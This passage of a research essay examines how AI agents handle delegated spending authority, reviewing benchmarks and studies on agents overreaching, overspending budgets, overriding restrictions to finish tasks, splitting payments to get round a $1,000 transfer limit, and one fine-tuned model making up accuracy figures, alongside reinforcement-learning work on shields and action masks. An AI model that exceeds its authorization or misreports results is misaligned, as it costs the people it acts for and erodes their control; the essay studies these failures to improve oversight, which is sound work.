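| Overreach would do direct harm, or would not (91 pairs of tasks) | 17.9% and 20.8% | 0.12 |
| Malicious instruction, or ordinary pressure (87 pairs of tasks) | 17.6% and 23.5% | 0.002 |
| Low reasoning effort, or high | 19.3% and 19.1% | 0.77 |
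| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% and 21.6% | Below 0.001 |

The harm comparison is the most direct evidence on learned judgment of stakes. Each pair kept the forbidden action the same, but in one version it would lose money, expose private data or do some other direct harm. An agent that weighed stakes well should have held back more often in that version. The difference was only 2.9 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a reliable difference, at 17.9% with harm and 24.4% without.

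A different test, which treats every run as independent, gives p = 0.002 for the same gap. Zhang and colleagues warn that this test overstates the evidence, because 24 runs of one pair share the same scenario. The result suggests that any effect of stakes on these models was small, but it doesn't prove that there was none.

Ordinary pressure led to more overreach than malicious instructions did. Operators who concentrate on attacks could miss ordinary pressure, such as a leftover preference from last year's trip, because it looks like helpful context. Extra reasoning didn't consistently reduce overreach. It lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%.

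### What the figures on consultation mean

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached less, even after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and field. But the researchers did not randomly assign which agents consulted the user. Agents may be more likely to ask in tasks where the boundary is easier to see, and they would have overreached less in those tasks anyway.

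Agents also asked many of their questions too late. Of the overreaching runs, 313 included at least one question to the user, and in 214 of those the agent asked nothing until after its first overreach. An agent that buys the insurance before asking whether the company wants it has already made the decision for the user.

The simulated user replied whenever the agent asked, never reversed a decision and refused every out-of-scope proposal it recognized. Most people are less reliable, and real reviewers approve many requests they should refuse, so asking may prevent less overreach in practice.

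The overall rate was 19.2%, and Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed what she authorized in one of them. But they built their tasks from known failures and added pressure to each, so the rate for everyday errands could be much lower. The benchmark could also undercount violations, because it checks only for the forbidden actions listed for each task.

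A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts on overreach matched a human's in 97 of 100. In one disagreement, a user had asked an AI agent to send her performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The model classed the extra details as useful context, but the human considered them overreach. An employee and her AI agent could differ in the same way over how much to tell a hotel.

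### When nothing prompts a question

AuthorizationBench compares agents under pressure, while AM-Bench (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a rule is left out. AM-Bench adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or scheduling a meeting. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which one of three things is ambiguous or missing: the goal, the context (information such as which file to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do or open).

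Five models in four harnesses tried every version three times, for 20,160 runs. The researchers scored each run against the complete version, including any rules the agent hadn't seen. A run succeeded only if it finished the task and broke none of the rules.

| Version of the task | Finished | Followed the rules | Did both | Asked for information or permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
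| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked most often when they didn't know the goal, but even then in fewer than a third of runs. A missing goal stops the work, so the agent has a reason to ask. When a constraint is missing, the agent finishes as often as before and reports success, and someone has to inspect its actions to find the problem. The hotel agent is in this position once the cap is gone, because it can book a room without a budget.

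However, the 4.7% score shows that agents don't guess a rule when nothing they are given indicates it, so it isn't a fair measure of bad judgment. In the complete version of the meeting task, the instructions forbid the agent to open protected profiles, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private information. The version with missing constraints removes both the ban and the warning, and invites the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". A sensible new employee given those instructions would open the profiles too, and under the Restatement's test she would probably have authority to do so.

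The ambiguous version is more revealing because it gives the agent a reason to hesitate. The meeting instructions tell the agent not to retrieve clearly secret material and to decide whether it needs the profile. Agents given ambiguous constraints still followed the intended rules in fewer than half of runs and asked in only 5.8%.

The experiment gave no replies to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what full answers could have achieved. They replaced each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. With constraints missing, rule-following would rise only from 4.7% to 9.4%, because the agents hardly ever asked. The estimate is generous, since it leaves out any rule the agent broke before it asked.

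How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Across the six incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. An operator who wants agents to ask more often may therefore do better to change the harness than the model.

### Written authority or judgment

Some designers would avoid the problem by making authority machine-readable, as payment mandates do. Zhu and Cai give a reason for this. They separate authority from capability, because a weak model can hold broad credentials and a strong one may have no permission to act. They rank authority from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to acting directly. They would expand an agent's authority only given evidence that it is bounded and that people can detect and recover from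 failures. On that view, an agent with no stated limit should start by recommending rooms.

AM-Bench supports stating the rules. Agents followed them in 98.7% of runs when the task specification was complete, but in only 4.7% when the constraints were missing. The rules were given in plain sentences and tool descriptions, without a signed record, so the result supports giving agents more information but not any particular format.

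A form that asks for limits is incomplete in the sense used in contract theory, because it can only ask about what its designer foresaw. Someone also has to decide what an empty field means. If the company leaves "maximum price" blank, software could read it as zero, as unlimited or as a provider's default, so the form still needs a rule for unstated limits. Reading blank fields strictly also leads people to fill them in without thinking, and a careless $5,000 is worse than a blank because the agent will treat it as permission to spend that much.

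The argument for relying on an agent's judgment is that people already delegate this way. No company lists every purchase an assistant may make, and the law requires only that the assistant interpret instructions reasonably. A capable model can identify the suite as out of character and the insurance as an extra.

However, the models in AuthorizationBench often interpreted requests too broadly, and they were barely more careful when overreach would do harm. Their behavior also varied between runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. Agents overreached at least once in 24.3% of agent-task pairs, and finished the task within scope all three times in only 63.6%. A company that tests its agent once on "find something near the venue" and gets a sensible booking has therefore learned little about how the agent will handle the same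 request next month.

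## How a stated limit changes behavior below it

Suppose the company adds one sentence to the hotel agent's instructions: "You can spend up to $500 on the room." The card still has no cap, so the limit depends entirely on how the model reads that sentence. The sentence clearly rules out the $520 room, but it's less clear how it should affect which cheaper room the agent chooses or how carefully the agent checks those rooms.

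### Three ways to read a limit

The agent might book nothing above $500 and otherwise act as it would have without the limit. It might treat $500 as an amount to spend, and choose a $480 room over a $280 one that would suit the employee just as well. Or it might treat the limit as approval of everything below it, and book the non-refundable $280 room without checking the dates because the price is under $500.

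A limit can change an agent's behavior in more than one way at once. With a $500 limit per trip, an agent could spend just under $500 every time and never ask a question. An operator that only counted violations would miss both behaviors.

Choosing the $480 room wastes $200. Skipping a question costs less per booking but is harder to notice. If an agent is 95% sure of the dates for the non-refundable room and the limit leads it to skip its $3 question, the company loses an average of $11 more than if the agent had asked.

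However, some principals want their agents to use the whole budget or to stop asking for approval. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) includes a procurement test in which an agent must spend a budget on equipment whose quality it has to discover, so leaving money unspent can be a mistake. A firm that tells its agent to pay a supplier's invoices under $5,000 without asking has approved routine invoices in advance, while an instruction never to pay more than $5,000 sets a maximum without approving any payment.

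"You can spend up to $500" is ambiguous because it sets a ceiling and also sounds like permission. An agent can infer that the company probably doesn't consider $450 extravagant, or it would have set a lower limit. But the limit doesn't suggest that the company would rather pay $450 than $280.

### What would tell them apart

An operator could test how its agent reads a limit by repeating the same booking with different limits and with none, and recording the price and the agent's checks and questions each time. If the $280 room is the best choice, the results would depend on which of the three readings the agent uses.

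| Change to the test | Agent only obeys the limit | Agent treats it as an amount to spend | Agent treats it as approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a $500 limit where there was none | Same room, same checks | Price moves toward $500 | Fewer checks and questions |
| Raise the limit from $500 to $800 | Same room | More expensive room | Any room under $800 can go through unchecked |
| Offer $30 travel insurance that nobody requested | Declines or asks, as before | May buy it to use the budget | May buy it because the total is still under the limit |

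The runs without a limit are essential because they show what the agent would spend anyway. Suppose an agent would choose a $600 room with no stated limit. It might pay $500 under a $500 limit and $600 under an $800 limit. Its spending would rise with the limit, but only because the $500 limit ruled out the $600 room.

### When agents exceed a stated limit

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain with each other over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer knew the retail price and its own budget. The seller also knew an estimated wholesale price and had instructions not to sell below it. The researchers told the buyer to get the lowest price it could, never exceed its budget, and reveal the budget only if necessary. Nothing outside the model enforced these instructions.

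The researchers repeated each negotiation with five budgets, from 80% of the wholesale price to 120% of the retail price. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller. The newest, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025, so the results come from models well behind today's best.

Acting as the buyer, GPT-4o-mini agreed to pay more than its budget in 0.36% of negotiations, o3 in 2.73%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in 11.76%. All the violations occurred when the budget was below the retail price, which made the purchase difficult. Two of the five budgets produced no violations, so o3's rate works out to about 4.6% for the other three.

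Newer models also miss their budgets on more complicated purchases. In *ComboShoppingBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to assemble baskets of products, with delivery fees and coupons affecting the total. They worded each budget as a maximum, an approximate target or a range. GPT-5.5 met the budget in 86.3% of the 291 tasks when it reasoned before answering, and in 61.9% when it didn't.

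Those failures aren't all overspending, because an agent given a range can also fail by spending too little. Some may be errors in arithmetic or coupon use rather than disregard for the limit. The cause matters to an operator because a calculator could fix a wrong total but wouldn't stop an agent from knowingly exceeding its budget.

A written rule can work well when it names the unwanted action. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether three coding models would override a restriction to finish a task. They took 100 real work sessions and had another model simulate what happened next. Without a written rule, each model overrode the restriction in roughly nine out of ten cases. An explicit rule ended this behavior in two of the models, but the third, Kimi K3, still overrode the restriction in 13 of the 100 cases.

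This is evidence that stating a limit can change behavior a great deal, though not reliably in every model. However, a spending limit is less specific than the rule in that test, because it sets only an amount and the agent must still decide which purchases below it are sensible.

### Higher limits and higher prices

In the negotiation study, buyers obtained smaller discounts as their budgets grew. The gap between the largest and smallest average discounts across budgets was nearly 9 percentage points.

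Part of that difference is unavoidable. An agent with a budget below the retail price has to get a discount or give up the purchase, while one with a larger budget can pay in full. But Zhu and colleagues observed that buyers with budgets at or above retail tended to accept an offer as soon as it was affordable. These buyers had been told to seek the lowest price, so they seem to have treated the limit more as approval of any price within it than as a maximum to obey.

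GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen models, four of the nine models tested, sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it. The seller then based its price on that figure, and the buyer accepted. Zhu and colleagues report that many buyers disclosed their budgets easily, but they don't give a rate.

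In those conversations, the seller used the buyer's limit as a target. This is less likely on an ordinary hotel website, where the price is posted. But if the company's agent were negotiating a group rate, it could lose money by telling the hotel that its limit was $500 per room.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the share of the available gain a buyer kept depended less on its maximum price in stronger models than in weaker ones. The available gain is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. OpenAI's o3 kept 44–50% of it whether its maximum price was low or high, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 42–48%.

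A higher limit can raise the price an agent pays even if the agent bargains the same way each time. Suppose a hotel would accept $200 for a room and the agent always settles halfway between that price and its limit. It pays $250 if its limit is $300, and $350 for the same room if its limit is $500. Paying more would make sense if the room were worth $500 to the company, but the company may have set a high limit only to make sure the agent could book a room.

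A principal can avoid some of this by stating the expected price as well as the maximum. "Rooms usually cost about $280; never pay more than $500" gives the agent a reason to question a $450 offer that the limit alone would allow.

### Spending on research tools

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents adjust their spending to what a task needs. The agents answered questions using tools with stated prices in invented units: 18 for a keyword search, 22 for opening a document, and 260 for a deep research tool that carried out a longer investigation. The agents paid for information rather than making purchases, but they faced a similar problem, because a larger budget let them afford more options without making those options more useful.

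On 72 questions, ordinary search results already contained the answer. Wu and colleagues gave three models each question with three different budgets:

| | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, average spending | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet, average spending | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, average spending | 116 | 191 | 248 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, share of questions with deep research | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.4% |

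All three models spent more as the budget grew, although the questions stayed the same. With the largest budget, Gemini used deep research on 14 of the 72 questions, up from one. Sonnet used it once, and GPT-5.4 never did.

Even Gemini used only about half of the 480-unit budget on average, so the models weren't trying to spend it all. Gemini's behavior fits the approval reading better. Deep research cost 260 units, so it was affordable only with the 480-unit budget, not with 90 or 240. Once the budget allowed deep research, Gemini used it much more often, even though cheaper evidence was enough.

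But a model that simply obeyed its budget could produce the same pattern. Wu and colleagues didn't test the questions without a budget, and Gemini might have used deep research even more often without one. The results show that raising a limit can increase spending, but not that stating a limit leads to more spending than stating none. The models also often disobeyed their budgets in the main test, where Gemini exceeded its budget on 99% of these questions and Sonnet on 74%.

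GPT-5.4's extra spending may have been partly useful. With the smallest budget, it spent an average of 34 units, less than the price of one search and one document, so it must have answered some questions without buying both. In the main test, it answered only about a quarter of these questions correctly, so an agent that spends very little may be guessing.

Another 115 questions required deep research, and the whole investigation cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 used the tool on none of them with a budget of 202. It used the tool on only one with a budget of 370 and three with a budget of 644, although both budgets were large enough to cover the investigation. Depending on the budget, it used no tools at all in 64% to 79% of runs.

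Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish staying within a budget from using the budget to guide decisions. A hotel-booking agent could fail in the same way if it always booked the cheapest room, even when the employee needed a more expensive one with wheelchair access. It would never exceed its $500 limit, but the company would have to replace the booking.

These results come from one run per question at each budget. The costs were also invented, and an agent may treat a fee for information differently from the price of a hotel room.

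### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare how the same agent handles the same purchases with and without a stated cap. One may exist, since the literature is new and scattered, but the closest studies each leave out part of this comparison.

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 shop for headphones priced from about $50 to $400. In half of the 720 conversations, the agent was given a maximum budget between $50 and $500 and told to keep it secret. In the other half, it was given a description of the shopper, such as a graduate student or an audiophile, with no dollar amount. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the shopper would pay.

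When the agent had only a description, the estimate rose by about $1.00 for every extra dollar the researchers meant the description to suggest, but it rose by only 21 cents per dollar when the agent had a numerical budget. The stated limit therefore had little visible effect on how the agent shopped, which is weak evidence against the agent trying to spend the full amount.

The instruction to keep the budget secret may have hidden some of the effect. Only one of the two groups had a description of the shopper, so the limit was not the only difference between them. The researchers also measured the estimated willingness to pay, not what the agent paid. An agent that asks the same questions with a $200 budget and a $500 budget could still make different purchases.

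The coding experiment in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* compares runs with and without a stated limit, but the limit was in tokens. When nothing enforced the limit, runs that stated it used 8% fewer tokens on average, 9,281 instead of 10,088. That was still about six times the limit of 1,532 tokens.

Even that small reduction may come from fewer very long runs rather than from the model using fewer tokens in general. The number of runs that reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens fell from 136 of 544 without the statement to 121 with it, which is enough to explain the whole drop in the average. A limit in dollars may also be easier to obey, because an agent can read a room's price but can't easily count its own tokens.

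The same experiment shows why a purchase test needs a control sentence. Under an enforced limit, adding an unrelated sentence about the evaluation raised the share of successful repairs by 7.2 percentage points. If the hotel agent behaved differently after reading "You can spend up to $500", the cause could be the presence of an extra sentence rather than the limit it states.

A company could therefore test an agent with three sets of instructions: one with the limit, one with an unrelated sentence of similar length, and one with neither. With each set, the agent should be tested on a choice between equally suitable rooms at different prices and on a non-refundable room with doubtful dates. The company could then see whether the limit makes the agent spend more in the first case and ask less in the second. None of these studies measured whether the agent asks less.

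## Whether training with explicit limits weakens learned judgment

A limit used during training could also change what an agent learns. Suppose a developer trains a hotel agent on thousands of simulated bookings, using a card that declines every charge above $500. The agent sometimes tries to book a $1,900 suite, the card declines the charge, and the agent books a cheaper room. After training, a company gives the agent a card with no cap. The agent may now book the suite, because the card always stopped it in training and it may never have learned to avoid the suite itself.

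### What the claim predicts

The claim is that a model trained with an outside check that always stops a costly error may never learn to avoid that error, and will then do worse where the check is missing than an otherwise identical model trained without it. If both models made the error there, training with the check would not be the cause.

If the claim is right, the weakness should be limited to expensive bookings. A $280 booking on the wrong dates is under the cap, so it goes through in training and lowers the agent's score, provided the developer's scoring checks the dates. The agent can therefore learn to check dates with or without a cap.

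A broader claim is that training a model with a spending cap makes it less careful about everything, including dates. This would happen only if the model learned something more general, such as that any purchase the card accepts is a good one.

### What a blocked action teaches

In reinforcement learning, what an agent learns from a blocked action depends on how the attempt affects its score. In this invented example, a correct booking earns 1 point, and the agent can either try the suite first or book the $280 room right away.

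| What happens to an attempt to book the suite | Score if the agent tries the suite first | Score if it books the $280 room straight away |
|---|---|---|
| The software removes the suite from the agent's options | Not possible | 1 |
| The card declines it at no cost, and the agent books the $280 room | 1 | 1 |
| The card declines it and the agent loses 0.2 points, then books the $280 room | 0.8 | 1 |
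| The booking goes through and counts as wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the card declines the suite and the agent loses no points, the agent scores 1 whether or not it tries to book the suite, so training doesn't discourage it from trying. A penalty of 0.2 points would. If the software removes the suite from the options, the agent never tries to book it and learns nothing about it.

A declined charge can hurt the agent's performance even if the developer sets no penalty, because the attempt uses up a step and the agent may run out of steps before it finds another room. Training with a spending cap could therefore teach some restraint by accident.

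Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents call an outside check of this kind a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one for a water tank that holds 100 liters. Once the inflow valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield blocks the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 liters. An agent that trains behind this shield has no experience of the tank overflowing.

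When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the developer has to decide how to score the action the agent chose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing it or giving it the same score as the safe replacement. They note that with the second option, the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions and will probably still choose some after training. They don't think punishment guarantees safe behavior either, so they recommend keeping the shield on after training in both cases.

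The effect of limits also depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that some algorithms eventually choose actions as though no outside intervention would block them. One example is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Algorithms that only maximize the total score adapt to the interventions and may learn to avoid them, for example by hiding from an overseer.

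Ideally, an agent that will later work without the block would learn to ignore it. But Q-learning can normally be relied on to achieve this only if the agent tries every action many times, and a block that never fails prevents that.

### Games with the shield removed

The most direct test used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents with a form of Q-learning. Some had a shield that blocked moves likely to end in a collision, and in two of the conditions the agent also lost 100 points for each blocked move. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

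| How the agent trained | Wins with the shield off | Wins with the shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

As the weakening claim predicts, the agent that trained behind a shield without penalties won 172 fewer games than the unshielded agent once the shield was removed. Penalties helped, but even with the strict shield, the agent regained fewer than half of those wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to moves that might lead to a collision later, not to the collision itself.

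With the shield on, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 games. A company that tested its hotel agent only with the cap in place could miss a similar weakness.

A shield can also help an agent learn to work without one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) used six tasks in which an agent had to reach a goal or catch an opponent on a grid without seeing everything around it. In some runs, the researchers turned the shield off after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training attempts, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. They measured how often, on average across the six tasks, the agents broke the safety rules.

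| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On at first, then suddenly off | 1,867 | 502 |
| On at first, then gradually off | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Agents that started with a shield later broke the rules less often than agents that never had one. The shield blocked their mistakes long enough for them to find good routes, and they then did most of their training without it, so they could learn from the mistakes they made. The Snake agents had no practice without a shield before their test. A developer could give the hotel agent similar practice by starting with the $500 cap and then removing it from a growing share of the simulated bookings.

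### What an agent fails to learn behind a mask

Action masking removes options before the agent chooses. Developers of game-playing agents use it mainly for moves the rules make impossible, such as opening a door when none is nearby.

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), agents gathered resources in a simple strategy game and were trained with a mask that hid units they couldn't command. With the mask, they averaged 40 points on all four map sizes. When the researchers removed it after training, the average fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest.

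But the agents trained with penalties instead of a mask did far worse on the larger maps, where none averaged more than 1 point. So many commands were impossible that these agents rarely found a useful one. On the smallest map, the agents trained with the harshest penalty gathered nothing, though they also gave none of the invalid commands the researchers counted. A hotel agent that loses too many points for a wrong booking could similarly learn not to book at all.

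The drop was much larger in a harder game. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to play Craftax, an exploration and survival game with 43 possible actions. The strongest agents trained with a mask scored 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it. Agents trained without a mask scored 43.9.

The researchers found a likely cause inside the networks. The masked agents represented situations where an action was possible much like situations where it wasn't, with a correlation of about 0.8. Training had never required them to tell the two apart. The researchers then also trained masked agents to predict which actions the mask would allow. This lowered the correlation to about 0.4, and the agents scored 43.2 when they relied on their own predictions.

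A developer could try the same remedy by having the hotel agent predict, before each purchase, whether the card will be declined. That would teach the agent where the cap is, but not which purchases are serious.

Training without a mask caused a different problem. An action that is useless almost everywhere, such as going down a staircase, becomes less likely each time it fails, even in the few places where the agent needs it. In Craftax, the probability that an agent standing on a staircase would go down fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% early in training, and took more than 100 million frames of play to recover. Similarly, a hotel-booking agent that learned only from its own expensive mistakes might avoid a $900 room even when an employee needed it.

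These results may not carry over to spending. Most masked moves are impossible, while a booking above the cap is possible but unauthorized. The game-playing agents were also trained from scratch, so they had no other way to learn about whatever the mask hid. A language model learns a great deal about hotels in pretraining, so it can predict that most employers would object to a $1,900 suite without ever having booked one. Training with a cap could weaken the model's use of that information, but wouldn't erase it.

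### Making the block a lesson

A stronger penalty can produce an agent that works safely on its own. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a backup controller that takes over when the agent proposes an unsafe action. The learning algorithm treats the attempt as the end of the run, with a score of −1 and no chance to earn more. They prove that the finished agent, working without the backup, satisfies

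risk of failure ≤ the backup controller's risk + *ε*,

where *ε* is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score in training. If the backup is safe and the agent learns well, the agent is also safe. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed well without the backup.

The drawback is that the agent also learns to avoid good actions that the backup would have stopped. A hotel-booking agent trained this way with a $500 cap would tend to avoid a $520 refundable room, even when booking for a company that has no cap and would prefer that room.

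In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained agents to fly a small drone with a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command just enough to make it safe. They warn that an agent "may grow dependent on the safety filter", and that penalizing the agent when the filter corrects it can reduce this dependence. They recommend a penalty that depends on the size of the correction, and the best one in their experiments grew with the square of that size. In the hotel case, a penalty of that kind would be far larger for trying to book the $1,900 suite than for trying to book the $520 room.

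Dependence on a safety filter is harmless if the filter always stays on, and some researchers design for that case. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can leave safety entirely to a filter and eventually perform as well as if its training had accounted for the safety constraints. *FAITH* (2026), a method for complex systems, leaves safety out of the task score for the same reason. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn to avoid actions that the filter would override, and the researchers call it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment.

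A company that trains an agent to use the company's own card could follow that advice. The developer of a general-purpose model usually can't, because it trains one model for many operators, who set different limits or none.

### Learning from many operators' rules

That variety could also be an advantage. Each action a limit blocks is an example of something a principal didn't want. A model might train on a thousand simulated companies, where one caps hotels at $300, another allows $800 for senior staff, and a third requires approval for anything non-refundable. Since no single number would fit them all, the model would have to learn what the rules have in common to predict what a new company would refuse. For example, many might be stricter about large payments, unfamiliar payees and irreversible purchases. The model could then apply those patterns when a company had stated no limit.

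However, a model could do well on the same training by learning only to look for a rule and follow it. When it found no rule, it might treat any action as allowed. Giving the reason for each refusal might help, since "this can't be refunded" applies to far more purchases than "over $300". The training would also need cases without a stated rule in which overreach still lowered the score, or the model would never practice the judgment it is supposed to learn.

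In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on prompts that listed the user's permissions and labeled the documents or tools with the permissions they required. Before answering, each model had to write down which permissions the request needed, which ones the user had, and whether they matched. The training examples included users with the right permissions, users with the wrong ones and members of the public with none. Because the same request could be allowed for one user and forbidden for another, a model couldn't succeed by memorizing which requests to refuse.

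The trained models refused nearly all unauthorized requests. When the user had permission, they carried out 94.5% to 96.1% of phone tasks correctly, within one percentage point of models trained on the tasks alone. When the researchers altered individual steps in one model's written check so that the permissions appeared not to match, its refusals rose from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that the model acted on the check rather than just writing it out.

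Li and colleagues describe this as making authorization part of the model's own reasoning, but the prompts in these tests stated the permissions, so the model only had to compare labels. The results show that training can make a model much better at applying a rule stated in the prompt, but not whether the model learned why anyone would restrict a tool or would hold back if the labels were missing. Similarly, the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned made up accuracy figures when nobody supplied them.

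### Two experiments on people

Economists have found that explicit limits can weaken people's voluntary restraint. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired students as worker and employer in a laboratory game. The worker received 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the employer received two points for each one given up. The employer could let the worker choose freely or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Workers chose an amount for each case before they knew whether the employer had imposed the minimum.

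| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given when free to choose | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The lowest minimum cut the average contribution by half. The highest minimum raised it, because it forced the least generous workers to give more than they would have chosen. Many workers saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Workers gave more when the rules of the game imposed the minimum than when the employer chose to impose it.

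The other experiment, reported in Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), followed ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centers began fining parents 10 shekels per child, then less than $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents about doubled over the next few weeks. The centers dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high for the remaining four weeks. Lateness didn't rise at the four centers that never introduced a fine.

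Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents came to see the extra time as a service they could buy. Another explanation they offer is that parents learned from the small fine how little the center would do about lateness. Parents could keep either belief after the fine was removed.

The effects in these experiments resemble the claimed weakening of judgment, but they probably have different causes. Falk and Kosfeld's workers reacted to what the minimum implied about the employer's opinion of them, and the parents may have stopped feeling guilty. A cap in reinforcement learning changes which actions raise the model's score, which can happen without anything like resentment or guilt. Yan's study of approval rules doesn't test the claim either, because it measured what people approved rather than what a model had learned.

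A model could still pick up some human reactions from text, such as treating an expense limit as an allowance, as many people in its training data do. This possibility is a reason to test the model, but finding the behavior wouldn't show that training with explicit limits had caused it.

The day-care result has a parallel in reinforcement learning that doesn't depend on feelings, because an agent can gain by accepting a small penalty. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and overreach loses 0.1. Overreaching then increases the agent's average score whenever it raises the chance of finishing by more than 10 percentage points. A developer who wants the model to treat a limit as binding therefore has to make the penalty larger than anything the model could gain by breaking it.

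### The test that would settle the question

No published study appears to have tested whether training with explicit limits weakens learned judgment in language-model agents that spend money. To test this, researchers would train copies of one model on the same simulated purchases, varying only how the software handles overspending. After training, they would give all the copies the same new tasks, with no caps or stated limits.

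| Training condition | What happens to an unauthorized $1,900 booking in training | Prediction with the caps removed |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | It goes through, and its cost lowers the score | The baseline for comparison |
| Cap, no penalty | The card declines it, and the score doesn't change | More overreach than the baseline if caps weaken judgment |
| Cap, with penalty | The card declines it, and the score falls | Close to the baseline if the penalty makes the block a lesson |
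| Many different caps, with reasons | The card declines it, the score falls, and the model learns why | No more than the baseline if varied rules teach the reasons behind them |

The researchers should count both attempted and completed overreach, before and after they remove the caps. While a cap is on, a model that keeps trying to book suites completes no more of those bookings than one that never tries, so only the count of attempts would distinguish the two models.

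In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) count both attempted and completed violations of a spending limit, although they train no models. They told two open-weight models not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time or split a payment to get around the limit. In one setting, software blocked forbidden transfers, and in the other it recorded them but let them through. On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked them and completed one in 41% when it let them through.

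Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed violations underestimates the risk. But the size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from separate runs, and the paper doesn't fully explain why fewer violations would occur when nothing blocked them. In one example, the model made a single $2,000 request in the run where the software blocked it, but sent two $1,000 payments in the run where nothing did. The weakening test should therefore count split payments as overreach too.

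The test should also include purchases the agent should make, such as an expensive room that an employee has a good reason to need. Otherwise, a model that had learned to refuse everything above $500 would appear to have the best judgment. Cheaper bookings with doubtful dates would test the broader claim that caps make a model less careful in general.

The researchers would need about 1,050 independent tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one group overreaching in 19% of tasks and another in 24%. They would also have to repeat the training several times in each condition, because two models trained the same way can still behave differently.

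## Combining enforced limits with learned judgment

Until someone runs that test, the company in the hotel case can't know whether a cap would make its agent less careful. It can still cap the card and rely on the agent's judgment below the cap. It can also add a second model that reviews what the agent is about to do.

### A ceiling with judgment beneath it

In the simplest combination, the card declines anything above $500 and the agent checks the dates and refund terms of smaller purchases. The cap limits the loss from any one purchase, whatever the model does. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for software that checks each tool call before it runs. The checks hold whatever the model outputs, provided they are correct and every action passes through them. A second card that the agent could use would break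 the guarantee. Racioppi also concedes that a call Mandato permits "can still be a bad idea".

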